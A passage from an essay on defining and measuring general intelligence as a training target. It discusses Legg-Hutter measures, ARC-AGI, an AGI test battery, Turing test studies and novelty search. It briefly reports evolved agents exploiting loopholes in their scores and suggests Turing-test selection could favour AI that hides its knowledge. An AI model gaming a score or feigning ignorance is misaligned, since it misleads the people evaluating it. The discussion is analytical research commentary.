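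Leike and Hutter also show that a bad choice of machine can make the agent itself perform badly. They build an AIXI that starts out nearly certain that departing from a fixed routine will lead to zero reward forever. As long as the routine yields reasonable reward, this AIXI never departs from it, so it never learns that its belief is false. If the routine predicts only one bit in three correctly, AIXI keeps following it and does worse than random guessing.

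These machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter themselves say that people should regard them as unnatural. A designer who isn't trying to rig the test would not choose one. But nobody has a good account of which machines are natural. Leike and Hutter describe a 2010 attempt to rate machines by how easily other machines could imitate them, but such ratings turned out not to exist. Another idea is to require a short translation between the chosen machine and a standard one, but then somebody has to choose the standard.

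The weights can't be dropped either. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, showed that the measure is biased unless someone restricts the choice of machine. He also proved a "No Free Lunch" result for a finite version of the measure. Such results show that all agents do equally well on average if every possible environment counts equally, so whoever ranks the agents has to favour some environments over others.

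Even a sensible machine gives most of the weight to very small environments. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost completely on those at or below 100 bits, which is about as much information as twelve characters of plain text. If a simulated kitchen takes a million bits to describe, its weight is 2^(−1,000,000), so Wozniak's coffee test has practically no effect on the score. A defender could answer that an agent able to master every simple environment would have learned how to learn, and would manage in the kitchen too. That may well be true, but it is a claim about how ability carries over to other tasks, and the score itself still barely measures performance in complex environments.

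### An approximation that runs

No algorithm can compute K in general. Confirming that a program is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter one, and no general method can tell whether a program that is still running will eventually stop. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) counts this among the measure's main limitations and suggests replacing the weights with ones that also account for running time.

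In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) avoided calculating the complexity of each environment by generating environments as random programs. If a coin toss decides each bit, a particular program of length L turns up with probability 2^(−L), so short programs turn up more often, roughly as the formula requires. Legg and Veness let an agent interact with each sampled environment and averaged the rewards, discarding programs that ran for too long. Their reference machine was a slightly extended version of BF, a programming language with eight symbols. They ran each environment twice, once with the rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score zero.

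They tested six kinds of agent, most of them on 10,000 samples each. In trials of 100,000 rounds, the random agent scored lowest. An agent that ignores its observations and picks the action with the highest average reward so far came next, followed by three versions of Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm. MC-AIXI, a program that approximates AIXI, scored highest. Most AI researchers would have predicted this order. Small changes to the machine, such as a different number of symbols on its tape, made little difference.

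This is decent evidence that an ordinary, simple reference machine doesn't produce nonsense, but it is limited because Legg and Veness tried only one machine, as they say themselves. They could check the ranking only against their own expectations about which agents were more intelligent, and they accept that no experiment can show a test of intelligence to be correct. This circularity isn't necessarily vicious. People first checked thermometers against their own sense of hot and cold, and later relied on them at temperatures nobody could safely feel. But the agents in this experiment were very simple, and a designer would need further reasons to trust the same measure on agents close to human ability.

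Legg and Veness acknowledge that the choice of machine favours some agents over others. A machine that resembled Lisp, a programming language built around lists, would favour agents that are good with lists. A very simple machine gives more weight to small abstract puzzles like those in some IQ tests. If a designer wants agents that cope with the real world and is willing to use a complex machine, Legg and Veness think the best choice is one whose structure closely resembles the world's, so that the test presents each challenge about as often as the world does. They didn't build one because such machines are far more difficult to develop.

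So the designer still needs some of the missing understanding to choose a reference machine. But much of the knowledge needed is about the world, whereas Premise 2 was about knowledge of intelligence. People know a great deal about physics, kitchens and offices without having a theory of the mind. This seems to be real progress against the circularity problem, but it doesn't solve it completely, because no simulation can include everything and the designer has to decide what to leave out. In a world without other agents, for example, an agent would get no credit for understanding what somebody else wants. To know which omissions are harmless, the designer needs some idea of what general intelligence draws on.

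### Efficiency in learning

Universal intelligence scores an agent on how well it performs, regardless of how it came to perform that way. The AI researcher François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that this kind of measure rewards the wrong thing, because a developer can produce skill at almost any task by supplying enough built-in knowledge or practice data. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks, taking into account its priors (what it knows at the start), its experience, and the difficulty of generalising from that experience to the test.

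Suppose two programs both win 80% of their games at an unfamiliar board game, one after 50 practice games and the other after 50 million. Their skill is equal, but under Chollet's definition the first is far more intelligent. It would score lower if its programmers had built in the winning strategy, or if the test games were nearly identical to the practice games. The memoriser that beat the learner in the earlier example would lose its advantage under this definition, because stored answers to the training tasks are useless on a test that differs enough from them.

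To compare candidates fairly, a tester has to fix the prior knowledge they may all start with. Chollet took his list of priors from research on human infants. It includes basic geometry and the ideas that objects persist and move as wholes, that some things are agents with goals, and that things can be counted. He chose human priors partly because he thought no system, including humans, can be intelligent over every possible task. A measure therefore needs a limited scope, and the human scope is the one people know how to recognise. A test that relied on English or school knowledge would also mix up what a candidate has learned with how well it learns. Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles around these priors.

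Chollet's definition is better than Legg and Hutter's for someone worried about memorisation, but it also puts more understanding of intelligence into the score. Its list of priors is a theory about the human mind, and if psychologists have got that theory wrong, the measure is wrong in the same way. The formal version also uses Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can calculate it exactly and anyone using it must approximate.

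### Tests borrowed from psychologists

Psychologists have tested human intelligence for over a century, but AI researchers have argued about general intelligence largely without using that work, which *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) calls surprising. An exception is *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its score is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of mental abilities that psychologists developed by studying which test results tend to correlate.

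Their battery covers ten abilities, each worth 10%. Some tasks are quite ordinary, such as listing as many uses of a pencil as possible, recalling the gist of a story, or identifying which flat shape can't be folded into a cube.

| Ability (10% each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
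| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

These scores date from October 2025, and newer models have since replaced both of these.

Hendrycks and colleagues say that equal weights are only one of many possible choices. The choice greatly affects how close a model looks to AGI. GPT-5 would score 90% (36 points out of 40) if only the first four abilities counted, and 35% (21 out of 60) if only the other six did. However, selection only has to compare candidates, and GPT-5 equals or beats GPT-4 on all ten abilities, so no choice of weights could put GPT-4 ahead. A designer doesn't need a theory of the weights in cases like this one. The weights matter when each candidate is better at something, as with agents A and B above.

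The total can also hide a serious weakness. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, considers an AI that scores 90% on speed and 0% on long-term memory storage. The two abilities still add 9 points to its total, although it is doubtful that an AI unable to retain anything new could be generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues make much the same point about a system that scores 90% overall but has no long-term memory, and they recommend reporting the whole profile of scores.

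"A Definition of AGI" also compares a mind to an engine whose performance is limited by its weakest parts. Taken literally, this suggests scoring a model by its worst ability instead of its average. GPT-4 and GPT-5 would then both score zero, because each scores zero on at least one ability, and selection on that score could not favor either. A rule that captures the definition better may therefore guide selection worse, which is a good reason to keep the definition problem separate from the path problem.

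Tasks borrowed from human tests may also be less informative about machines, because abilities that are correlated in people may not be correlated in machines. A short test can reveal a lot about a person because human abilities tend to rise and fall together, and Legg and Hutter note that IQ scores predict academic performance well. But they also note that some of the memory and arithmetic tasks in those tests are trivial for a computer and reveal very little about its intelligence. GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories, which would be a very strange profile for a person.

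Some critics think that intelligence tests for humans are themselves circular. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues review the complaint that psychologists can validate these tests only by appealing to other intelligence tests. The psychologist Edwin Boring remarked in 1923 that intelligence is what the tests test. One possible reply is to treat the general score as shorthand for the way people's results correlate, without claiming that a single thing in the mind causes the correlation. This is a reasonable way to describe test results, but it is less useful to a designer, who wants a high score to mean that the candidate will also do well on tasks outside the battery. Past correlations give no assurance of that.

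### Who supplies the goals

All of these measures score a candidate on how well it solves a problem it is given. Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, object that this leaves out the more basic part of intelligence. They argue that Legg and Hutter's definition assumes an agent already separate from its environment, with certain capacities and a clearly defined goal. Real agents acquire these gradually. A baby, for example, has to learn to talk before it can say anything clear. In their view, general intelligence starts with forming or identifying problems, well before solving them.

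They also argue that nobody can avoid this by giving the agent a universal goal that covers all others, because any action that serves some goals will frustrate others. This seems true of a fixed sequence of actions but not of an agent that learns. Suppose pressing the left button gains a point and pressing the right button loses one in one environment, and the buttons are swapped in another. An agent that always presses left averages zero across the two. An agent that tries left once and then sticks with whichever button gains points will, over 100 rounds, gain 100 points in the first environment and 98 in the second.

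The learner has this advantage because each environment is regular. If every possible sequence of gains and losses counted equally, the first result would not help predict the second, and the learner would also average zero. So the weights in a formal measure have to favour regular environments. This assumes that the world is regular, which is a fairly safe assumption.

This reply does not answer Weinbaum and Veitas's more basic point that a score supplying every problem does not directly measure how well a candidate finds problems worth solving. Deutsch's complaint about fixed objectives is similar. A designer could build environments that reward only agents that set themselves useful intermediate goals, and that might cover much of the ability. Weinbaum and Veitas's own alternative gives a designer even less to work with. They describe open-ended intelligence as a concept that "can never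 be spoken of clearly", and accept that a concept gets harder to formalise as one gives up more assumptions. If they are right about what general intelligence is, Premise 3 looks stronger.

### From a measure to a training score

In 2008 Legg proposed evolving agents on a smooth series of intelligence tests. In a smooth series, a slightly better agent gets a slightly better score, which a search that moves in small steps needs. The universal measure looks suited to this, at least at the bottom of the scale, because it separates very weak agents. A random agent scores lowest, one with a simple table scores higher, and one with a two-round table scores higher still.

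In Legg and Veness's experiment, MC-AIXI scored highest in trials of 100,000 rounds but did less well relative to the simpler agents in shorter trials, because its more complex model of the world takes longer to learn. A designer who used short trials to save computing time could have discarded the best agent.

The experiment also only graded six agents that people had already written. It does not show that small random changes to a Q-learning program would ever produce something like MC-AIXI. Tests can get harder gradually even when there are no intermediate programs between those that pass one test and those that pass the next, so a search could get stuck, as it could at TEAL in the word game. Whether this happens depends on the search and cannot be determined from a definition of intelligence.

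The Hendrycks battery is even harder to use for training. It describes kinds of task and leaves the grading to human judgement, while training may need millions of grades. A designer could replace the graders with a fixed set of questions, but then selection would favour candidates that fit those questions. Hendrycks and colleagues usually treat success on any particular dataset as necessary but not sufficient, and they warn that companies sometimes train on material very similar to the tests. The battery also gives almost no guidance at the start of training, since a network with random parameters would score about zero on questions about the end of the Cold War or the forces on a moving object. GPT-4 did start with partial marks, but most of them came from its training on text.

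## Tasks chosen because they seemed to require general intelligence

A designer can reject Premise 2 without defining general intelligence. It might be enough to name one task that only a general intelligence could do, and to score candidates on it. Whatever learned to do the task would then have general intelligence, even if nobody could define it. The task would be a proxy, and the designer would only need to know about general intelligence that the task requires it.

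It is hard to know whether a task requires general intelligence, because the claim that it does covers every possible way of doing the task. The usual evidence is that people who do the task well are generally intelligent. But the fact that people who play chess well can also talk, cook and find their way home shows very little about whether a machine could play chess well without those other abilities.

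### Chess, Go and StarCraft

For decades chess was the favourite candidate for a task that required general intelligence. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would be generally intelligent, and might turn down a game because it was bored and would rather talk about poetry. Deep Blue, which could not hold a conversation, beat the world champion in 1997.

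Researchers then turned to Go, which has far too many positions for Deep Blue's style of search. Strong players often say they choose moves by feel, so a winning program seemed likely to need something like intuition. In 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, which could only play Go, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, four games to one. StarCraft II, a computer game in which players build armies in real time and can't see most of the map, looked harder still because it seemed to require long-term planning and guessing what an opponent was hiding. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the game's top league in 2019, but DeepMind had trained separate agents for each of the three species that players can choose.

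The learning methods were more general than the players they produced. DeepMind used one algorithm, AlphaZero, for chess, Go and shogi, but trained a new network for each game. Chess programs improved by searching ever more narrowly for winning moves, which Deutsch regards as the opposite of what a general intelligence needs. His view seems fair for the trained players, but it leaves out the algorithms that trained them, which became less specialised over time.

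These guesses failed partly because people tend to pick tasks that people find hard. *What is intelligence?* (Vastola, 2025) discusses Moravec's paradox, the observation that things easy for humans can be very difficult for machines. Recognising a friend's face feels effortless only because a large amount of specialised brain tissue handles it. Perhaps chess seems to demand the whole mind because people have no brain tissue specialised for it.

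### What selection keeps

Selection keeps whatever raises the score, regardless of why the designer chose the task. Two of the anecdotes that Lehman and colleagues collected show how a task can therefore fail to serve the designer's purpose.

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks and scored them on their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. He hoped for limbs or snake-like wriggling, but got tall, stiff towers that fell over. If a tower ten metres high topples, its centre ends up about five metres away, which gives an average speed of half a metre per second without any walking. Some creatures added a somersault to get further. To stop this, Sims had to let each creature settle before scoring began.

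Another experiment is closer to the present question because the researchers meant the task to require learning. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved networks that had to decide whether to eat each of a series of objects, with a reward for eating food and a punishment for eating poison. They changed which objects were poisonous in every generation so that networks could not inherit the answer and would have to learn it. The best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensory input. Food and poison had always strictly alternated, so a network could get everything right by treating each object as the opposite of the last one. This strategy stopped working when the researchers shuffled the order.

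These researchers had carefully ruled out one shortcut but missed another. Lehman and colleagues picked their stories from 90 submissions, partly for their surprise value, so we can't tell from them how often this happens. But Lehman and colleagues think it is probably the most common way digital evolution surprises people, and they add that exploiting a loophole is often simpler than doing what the experimenter wanted.

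In both cases the problem was easy to fix once somebody looked at what the candidates were doing. Anyone can see that a falling tower isn't walking. But a candidate that passes a test of general intelligence by a shortcut may look just like one that passes by thinking until somebody tries it on a different task, and the designer has to know which other tasks to try.

### Leaving the definition to a judge

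In 1950 Turing proposed a test without a fixed task. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both of which try to seem human, and then decides which is the person. The machine passes if interrogators can't reliably tell. Interrogators can ask about anything, so programmers can't prepare the machine for just one subject, and nobody has to define intelligence.

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran this test with 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online participants. Each interrogator had five minutes to talk to both witnesses at once on a split screen. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games, with a median length of eight messages. The machines were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.1, and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. In some games GPT-4.5 and Llama also had instructions to adopt the persona of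 an introverted 19-year-old who likes internet culture, uses slang, mostly writes messages of fewer than five words and doesn't pretend to know much about the world.

| Machine | Games in which the interrogator took it for the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% |

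Interrogators guessing at random would have picked the machine as the human half the time. They picked GPT-4.5 with the persona more often than that, so it seemed more human to them than the actual humans did.

These results are discouraging for anyone who wants to use the test for training. The persona doubled GPT-4.5's score without changing the model's parameters. ELIZA did as well as GPT-4o, a far more capable program, partly because some interrogators thought that no AI would be so rude. Not knowing something was one of the best clues that a witness was human, so selection on this score might well favour candidates that hide their knowledge.

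In reply to the suspicion that machines pass the Turing test with superficial tricks, Jones and Bergen point out that a machine has to seem more human than a real person in the same game. They argue that stylistic mistakes can make a machine fail, but that it needs more than good style to pass. They are partly right, since GPT-4.5 also had to keep up a conversation, and ELIZA came nowhere near passing. However, interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures humanlikeness and does not directly test intelligence. They suggest trying longer games, expert interrogators and rewards for accuracy, all of which might make the test more demanding.

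One of Deutsch's two objections to training on the test is that it needs a judge who can think. If the judge is a program, the designer already has what training was meant to produce. If the judge is a person, that person's understanding replaces the missing definition. Training could still work this way, because there are plenty of people to act as judges, but it would be slow. To tell a program that wins 55% of its games from one that wins 50%, a designer needs about 800 five-minute conversations with each, which take more than 130 hours in total, and training may involve a great many such comparisons.

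His other objection, described earlier, is that a program that keeps the judge unsure for longer is not necessarily any closer to thinking. Jones and Bergen did not train anything, but their results support him. By their measure, ELIZA and GPT-4o are about equally close to passing, and GPT-4.5 gets much closer when instructed to write less and show less knowledge.

### Puzzles that people find easy

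Chollet built the ARC-AGI puzzles around his definition of intelligence as efficiency in learning. The puzzles reverse the usual way of choosing tasks. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded and which runs the tests, looks for tasks that are "easy for humans, hard for AI" (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026).

In the first version, from 2019, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for instance by filling every enclosed area with yellow, and the solver has to apply the same rule to a new grid. Each puzzle is unique, so stored answers don't help, and it gives too few examples for statistical pattern-matching. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle on average.

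The first competition, in 2020, drew 913 teams. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the winning program solved about 20% of the private puzzles by brute force, trying combinations of operations that people had written by hand. This is far from efficient learning, and programs of this type dominated for another three years. In 2024 the best technique, which continued training a network on each puzzle's examples during the test, reached 53.5%. OpenAI's o1 and o3 models, which reason at length before answering, then made a breakthrough.

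The foundation released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It kept the grids but made each puzzle require several steps of reasoning, which took people about 300 seconds. According to *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026), the foundation tested the puzzles on over 400 untrained people and required that at least two people solve each one within two attempts. Early AI scores were low. eWeek lists 1.3% for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.0% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7, and Chollet and colleagues reported 3.0% for o3 in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) gives 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5, at $2.20 per puzzle, and 54% for Poetiq's system built on Gemini 3 Pro, at $30 per puzzle. In July 2026 the foundation reported 92.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

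The foundation attributes the collapse of its first two tests partly to a real improvement in the models' reasoning, which also showed up in programming. But it believes that training had also covered the space of possible puzzles, whether or not developers intended this. A developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the reasoning that worked. After that, a new puzzle is seldom very different from those used in training. Varied training makes memorising single answers less useful, as in the earlier example of the memoriser and the learner, but a candidate can still specialise in one kind of puzzle.

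Gemini 3 Deep Think appears to have seen a good deal of ARC-AGI material. While solving a puzzle, it referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC-AGI uses the same colour code, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor colours. This is not surprising, since many of the puzzles are public, and it doesn't show how much of the model's score depended on that exposure.

### Games without instructions

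ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small games. Designers made each game by hand, and ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) stresses that the games come with no instructions, rules or stated goals. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, can press a few keys or click on a cell, and has to find out what these actions do and what counts as winning. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation used only games that at least two of them completed.

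The foundation also tested games for novelty by comparing program lengths. If a single program that could play two games was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined, the games were probably too similar. This roughly resembles a comparison of Kolmogorov complexity, but it uses the foundation's own programs instead of the shortest possible ones. To rule out luck, the foundation required that a player acting at random solve a level no more than once in 10,000 tries.

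If a person needs h actions to finish a level and an AI needs a, the AI's score for that level is

(h/a)²

with the ratio h/a capped at 1.15. An AI that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 therefore gets 1%. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, out of a total of 15. An AI that finishes only the first two levels, with twice as many actions as a person, gets (1 + 2) × 0.25 / 15, or 5% for the game. A very low score can thus hide some real progress.

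When ARC-AGI-3 was released, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later scored 0.43%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Scores then rose quickly, with GPT-5.6 Sol reaching 7.8% and GPT-6 Astra reaching 62.7% in September 2026, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

Astra also scored 99.9% with a different *harness*, the software that passes the game to the model and controls what it can keep between turns. In the foundation's Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The other harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations. OpenAI had argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that its models did badly without these features. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that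 only Astra's 62.7% is comparable with Sol's 7.8%.

The foundation had expected machines to keep needing many more actions than people, even in games the machines could win. But with the second harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. People are still far cheaper: Astra's run with the Standard harness cost $26,098 for 55 games, or about $475 each, whereas the foundation paid people roughly $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. So whether Astra learns more efficiently than a person depends on the foundation's decision to count actions and leave out computing costs. The definition problem remains in this test, even though its designers had thought about it for years.

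The foundation says it is "not claiming that it is AGI", and it warned at launch that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence. It reasons that the games, unlike the real world, have fixed mechanics and goals. It is considering open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement (AI that improves AI) for the next test.

The foundation also tries hard to keep developers from training for ARC-AGI-3. Only 25 of the 135 games are public, and those are easier than the private ones and have different mechanics. An experiment with a harness from Duke University shows why this matters. In a variant of one game, the harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1%, but in another game the model scored 0.0% with or without it. Much of the credit for the 97.1% seems to belong to the harness's designers. A designer of training environments who uses a revealing task as a training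 score is doing what the foundation is trying to prevent. ARC-AGI-3 may be a good test of systems trained on other things but a poor target for training.

### Whether the redesigns are progress

On a favourable reading, people learn what they had meant by intelligence from each test that turns out not to require it. Deep Blue showed that search was enough for chess. The grid puzzles showed that enough practice on similar puzzles could replace much of the learning they were meant to require, so ARC-AGI-3 added the need to explore and find a goal. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the gap between AI and human-level intelligence as "definitionally a moving target". People could then work through the circle in rounds, and to begin they would only need to be able to recognise general intelligence. In each round, they would see that the latest winner isn't generally intelligent, ask what it lacks, and test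 for that next.

Vastola describes a similar argument by the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who compares intelligence with flight. The Wright brothers did not need a precise definition of flight, because anyone could see that their planes were staying up longer and going further. This is a good reason to think people can notice progress without a definition. But flight time and distance are close to what people wanted from an aeroplane, while a chess rating is much further from what people want from general intelligence, which includes competence at tasks nobody has listed.

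On an unfavourable reading, the repeated redesign shows that nobody ever specified the target. People who deny that a machine is generally intelligent after it passes are using a standard that the test didn't contain. Vastola complains about people who define intelligence as whatever AI can't do yet. The foundation doesn't really do this, since it defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and it said beforehand that a perfect score would not settle whether a machine had AGI. But somebody has to choose which skills represent "any skill", and that choice keeps changing.

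The favourable reading fits the record somewhat better, because the systems that pass the tests have become much broader, which would be odd if the tests had changed without direction. Deep Blue could only play chess, while Astra works out the rules of unfamiliar games and has solved five of the open Erdős problems described earlier. However, the tests explain little of that breadth, which presumably came mainly from training on text and many other tasks. The record is better evidence that people can improve their measurements of general intelligence over time than that they can pick a telling task and train towards it.

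Further rounds may also be harder to design. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years, ARC-AGI-2 about sixteen months, and ARC-AGI-3 less than six months if the 99.9% counts. The method depends on finding tasks that untrained people can do and machines can't, and there may not be many left that fit on a screen. Most people have never made a scientific discovery, so examiners probably could not calibrate a test of open-ended innovation on ten members of the public and would have to decide for themselves what counted as success.

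## Why a correct score may not lead to its target

A test that ranked finished minds correctly would solve the definition problem, but training on it could still fail, because most of training involves candidates that are nowhere near finished. The computer scientists Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman imagine breeding bacteria for intelligence by giving them IQ tests and keeping the best scorers. IQ tests compare people reasonably well, but every bacterium would score zero, so the breeder would have no basis for choosing among them.

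### Sparse and deceptive scores

An IQ test is a *sparse* score for bacteria, meaning that almost no candidate earns any points. More attempts can sometimes make up for this, as in the earlier example of picking environments at random, but bacteria are so unlikely to score that no realistic number of attempts would help.

Selecting harder on a deceptive score only brings candidates to a dead end sooner. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) gives the example of a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that grips a finger at each end. If the score is the distance between the fingers, pulling outwards raises it but tightens the tube. To escape, the wearer must first push the fingers together, which lowers the score.

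The breeder could try to replace the zeros with partial credit, perhaps for reacting quickly to food, but that might well be deceptive too. Human ancestors included flatworms and, long before them, clumps of cells, and there is no particular reason to think these reacted faster than everything else alive at the time. They were stepping stones, intermediate results that made the target reachable without resembling it.

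Lehman and Stanley (2011) generalize from cases like this in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, arguing that "most ambitious objectives do not illuminate a path to themselves". They reason that a score usually measures resemblance to the target, and that the more ambitious the target, the less its stepping stones resemble it. They accept that selecting for a modest target often works. Their claim about "most" ambitious objectives is hard to test, since nobody has a list of such objectives to count.

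The traditional remedy is a series of graded tasks, each building on the one before. This can work, but the designer has to know the intermediate steps in advance. For general intelligence, the designer would have to understand how it develops as well as what it is, which is even more than Premise 2 requires.

### Searching for novelty

Lehman and Stanley deny Premise 1. Their alternative, *novelty search*, selects candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones, regardless of how close they are to the target.

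In a maze, the designer first chooses a *behaviour description*, a record of what each robot did. It could be as simple as the position where the robot stood when time ran out. The program runs every robot in the current population and compares its description with those of the others. It also compares it with an *archive*, a permanent store of past robots that were unusually novel when they first appeared. The novelty of robot x is its average distance from its k nearest neighbours in this combined collection:

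ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

where μ₁ to μₖ are the neighbours' descriptions. The robots with the highest ρ become the parents of the next generation, and any robot whose ρ is above a set threshold joins the archive.

Suppose k is 3. A robot that stops in a crowded dead end, with neighbours 1, 1 and 4 metres away, has a novelty of 2. Another that stops in an empty corridor, with neighbours 8, 9 and 10 metres away, has a novelty of 9. The program favours the second robot, even if only a thin wall separates the first from the exit. The archive discourages the search from returning to places already explored.

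The designer still has to check whether any robot has reached the exit, or the search would never stop. So novelty search requires the designer to recognise success, but not to measure how close a failure came. Being able to recognise success is the weakest grade of understanding described earlier, and people probably have it for general intelligence.

Lehman and Stanley argue that a search like this won't wander forever, because there are only so many simple things to do. A two-legged robot that earns credit for novelty will first find various ways of falling over. When it has used those up, it has to stay upright for a while to do anything new.

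### The maze experiments

Lehman and Stanley tested this on simulated robots controlled by evolved neural networks. Each robot had six sensors that measured distance to walls and four that showed the rough direction of the exit. One version of the program selected for novelty and another for closeness to the exit, with all other settings the same. A third assigned scores at random.

Each run allowed up to 250,000 trials. On a medium maze, novelty search and selection for closeness both succeeded in all 40 runs, but novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average and selection for closeness about 56,000. The hard maze had dead ends near the exit, so a robot had to move well away from the exit to reach it.

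| Search on the hard maze | Runs that reached the exit |
|---|---|
| Selection for closeness to the exit | 3 of 40 |
| Random selection | 4 of 40 |
| Novelty of end position | 39 of 40 |
| Novelty of distance from the exit | 11 of 40 |
| Novelty of end position, two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 |
| Closeness to the exit, two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 |

Closeness to the exit was a correct score because only a robot at the exit could get the maximum. But choosing robots by this score was no more useful than choosing them at random.

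Lehman and Stanley designed the hard maze to be deceptive, so this result can't show how common deceptive scores are. Their book chapter partly addresses this by testing each method ten times on each of 360 randomly generated mazes. Novelty search solved significantly more of them than selection for closeness. But all the methods did worse as the mazes got harder, and few mazes whose shortest route was longer than 80 squares were reliably solved by any method. Lehman and Stanley take this as tentative evidence that some specific targets may be out of reach from a random start, whichever kind of search the designer uses.

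They also tried a two-legged walking robot, recording its position once a second for 15 simulated seconds. Over 50 runs, the best robots from novelty search walked 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres for those from selection for distance. More than 40% of the runs that selected for distance ended with gaits of fewer than four steps, which carry a robot a little way before it falls.

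Jean-Baptiste Mouret replicated the maze result in 2009 with a different evolutionary algorithm. According to Lehman and Stanley, he found that selecting for novelty alone reached a solution fastest, while selecting for both novelty and closeness to the target gave more exact solutions. This suggests that scoring closeness to the target is still useful near the end of a search.

### Choosing what counts as different

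One objection is that the experimenter chose the behaviour description, and end position suits a maze well because the target is itself a position. Lehman and Stanley acknowledge that the choice biases the search and takes careful thought. When they described each robot only by its distance from the exit, the success rate fell to 11 runs in 40. Robots in different parts of the maze could then count as identical, so the search could miss a stepping stone that was as far from the exit as a dead end.

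However, novelty search worked even with some poor descriptions. It still solved the hard maze consistently when the description gave only the quarter of the maze where the robot stopped. It also worked when the description listed the robot's position at 200 moments, most of which had little to do with getting out. The designer had to know that location mattered but not which way the robot should go, which is less than they would need to know to write a good score.

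It isn't clear what would correspond to location for general intelligence. If the description is the text that a candidate writes, a program that prints random letters will be novel every time. If it is a list of the tasks that the candidate can do, somebody has to choose the tasks, which brings back the coverage problem. Somebody still has to judge what matters, but in choosing the description rather than the score. That judgement became much easier in the mazes, but nobody has shown that it would for general intelligence.

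Lehman and Stanley reject the claim that novelty is just another objective. They argue that an objective picks out a region where the search should end up, whereas novelty depends on where the search has already been and keeps changing. That seems right, but the circularity problem doesn't depend on whether we call novelty an objective, because a designer can write a novelty score without aiming it at the target.

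### Large spaces, and keeping the best of each kind

Novelty search does badly when there are endless ways to be different and hardly any of them are useful. Lehman and Stanley showed this by removing two outer walls from the hard maze. Robots could then wander into open ground and stop somewhere new without learning anything about mazes. Novelty search found the exit in 5 runs out of 100. Selection for the original score, closeness to the exit, also did badly, finding it in 2.

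One remedy is to give no credit for novelty unless a candidate meets a minimum standard, such as staying inside the maze. Another is to bring back the score, but only to compare candidates that behave similarly, as *quality-diversity* methods do. The best-known of these methods is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune introduced in 2015. The designer divides possible behaviours into a grid, and the program stores the highest-scoring candidate found so far in each cell. It repeatedly picks a stored candidate, changes it slightly and scores the result. The new candidate goes into the cell that matches its behaviour if that cell is empty or holds a lower-scoring one.

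Suppose the best shuffling robot covers five metres and the best hopping robot covers two. Ordinary selection would discard the hopper. MAP-Elites keeps it because no other hopper has done better, and a later change to the hopper may produce a runner that covers nine metres.

A designer using MAP-Elites can therefore manage with a weaker score. The score doesn't have to show whether hopping is more promising than shuffling, because hoppers compete only with other hoppers. But the designer has to choose a grid as well as a score. The grid can't include every feature that might matter, since ten features with ten divisions each already make ten billion cells.

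### An archive of coding agents

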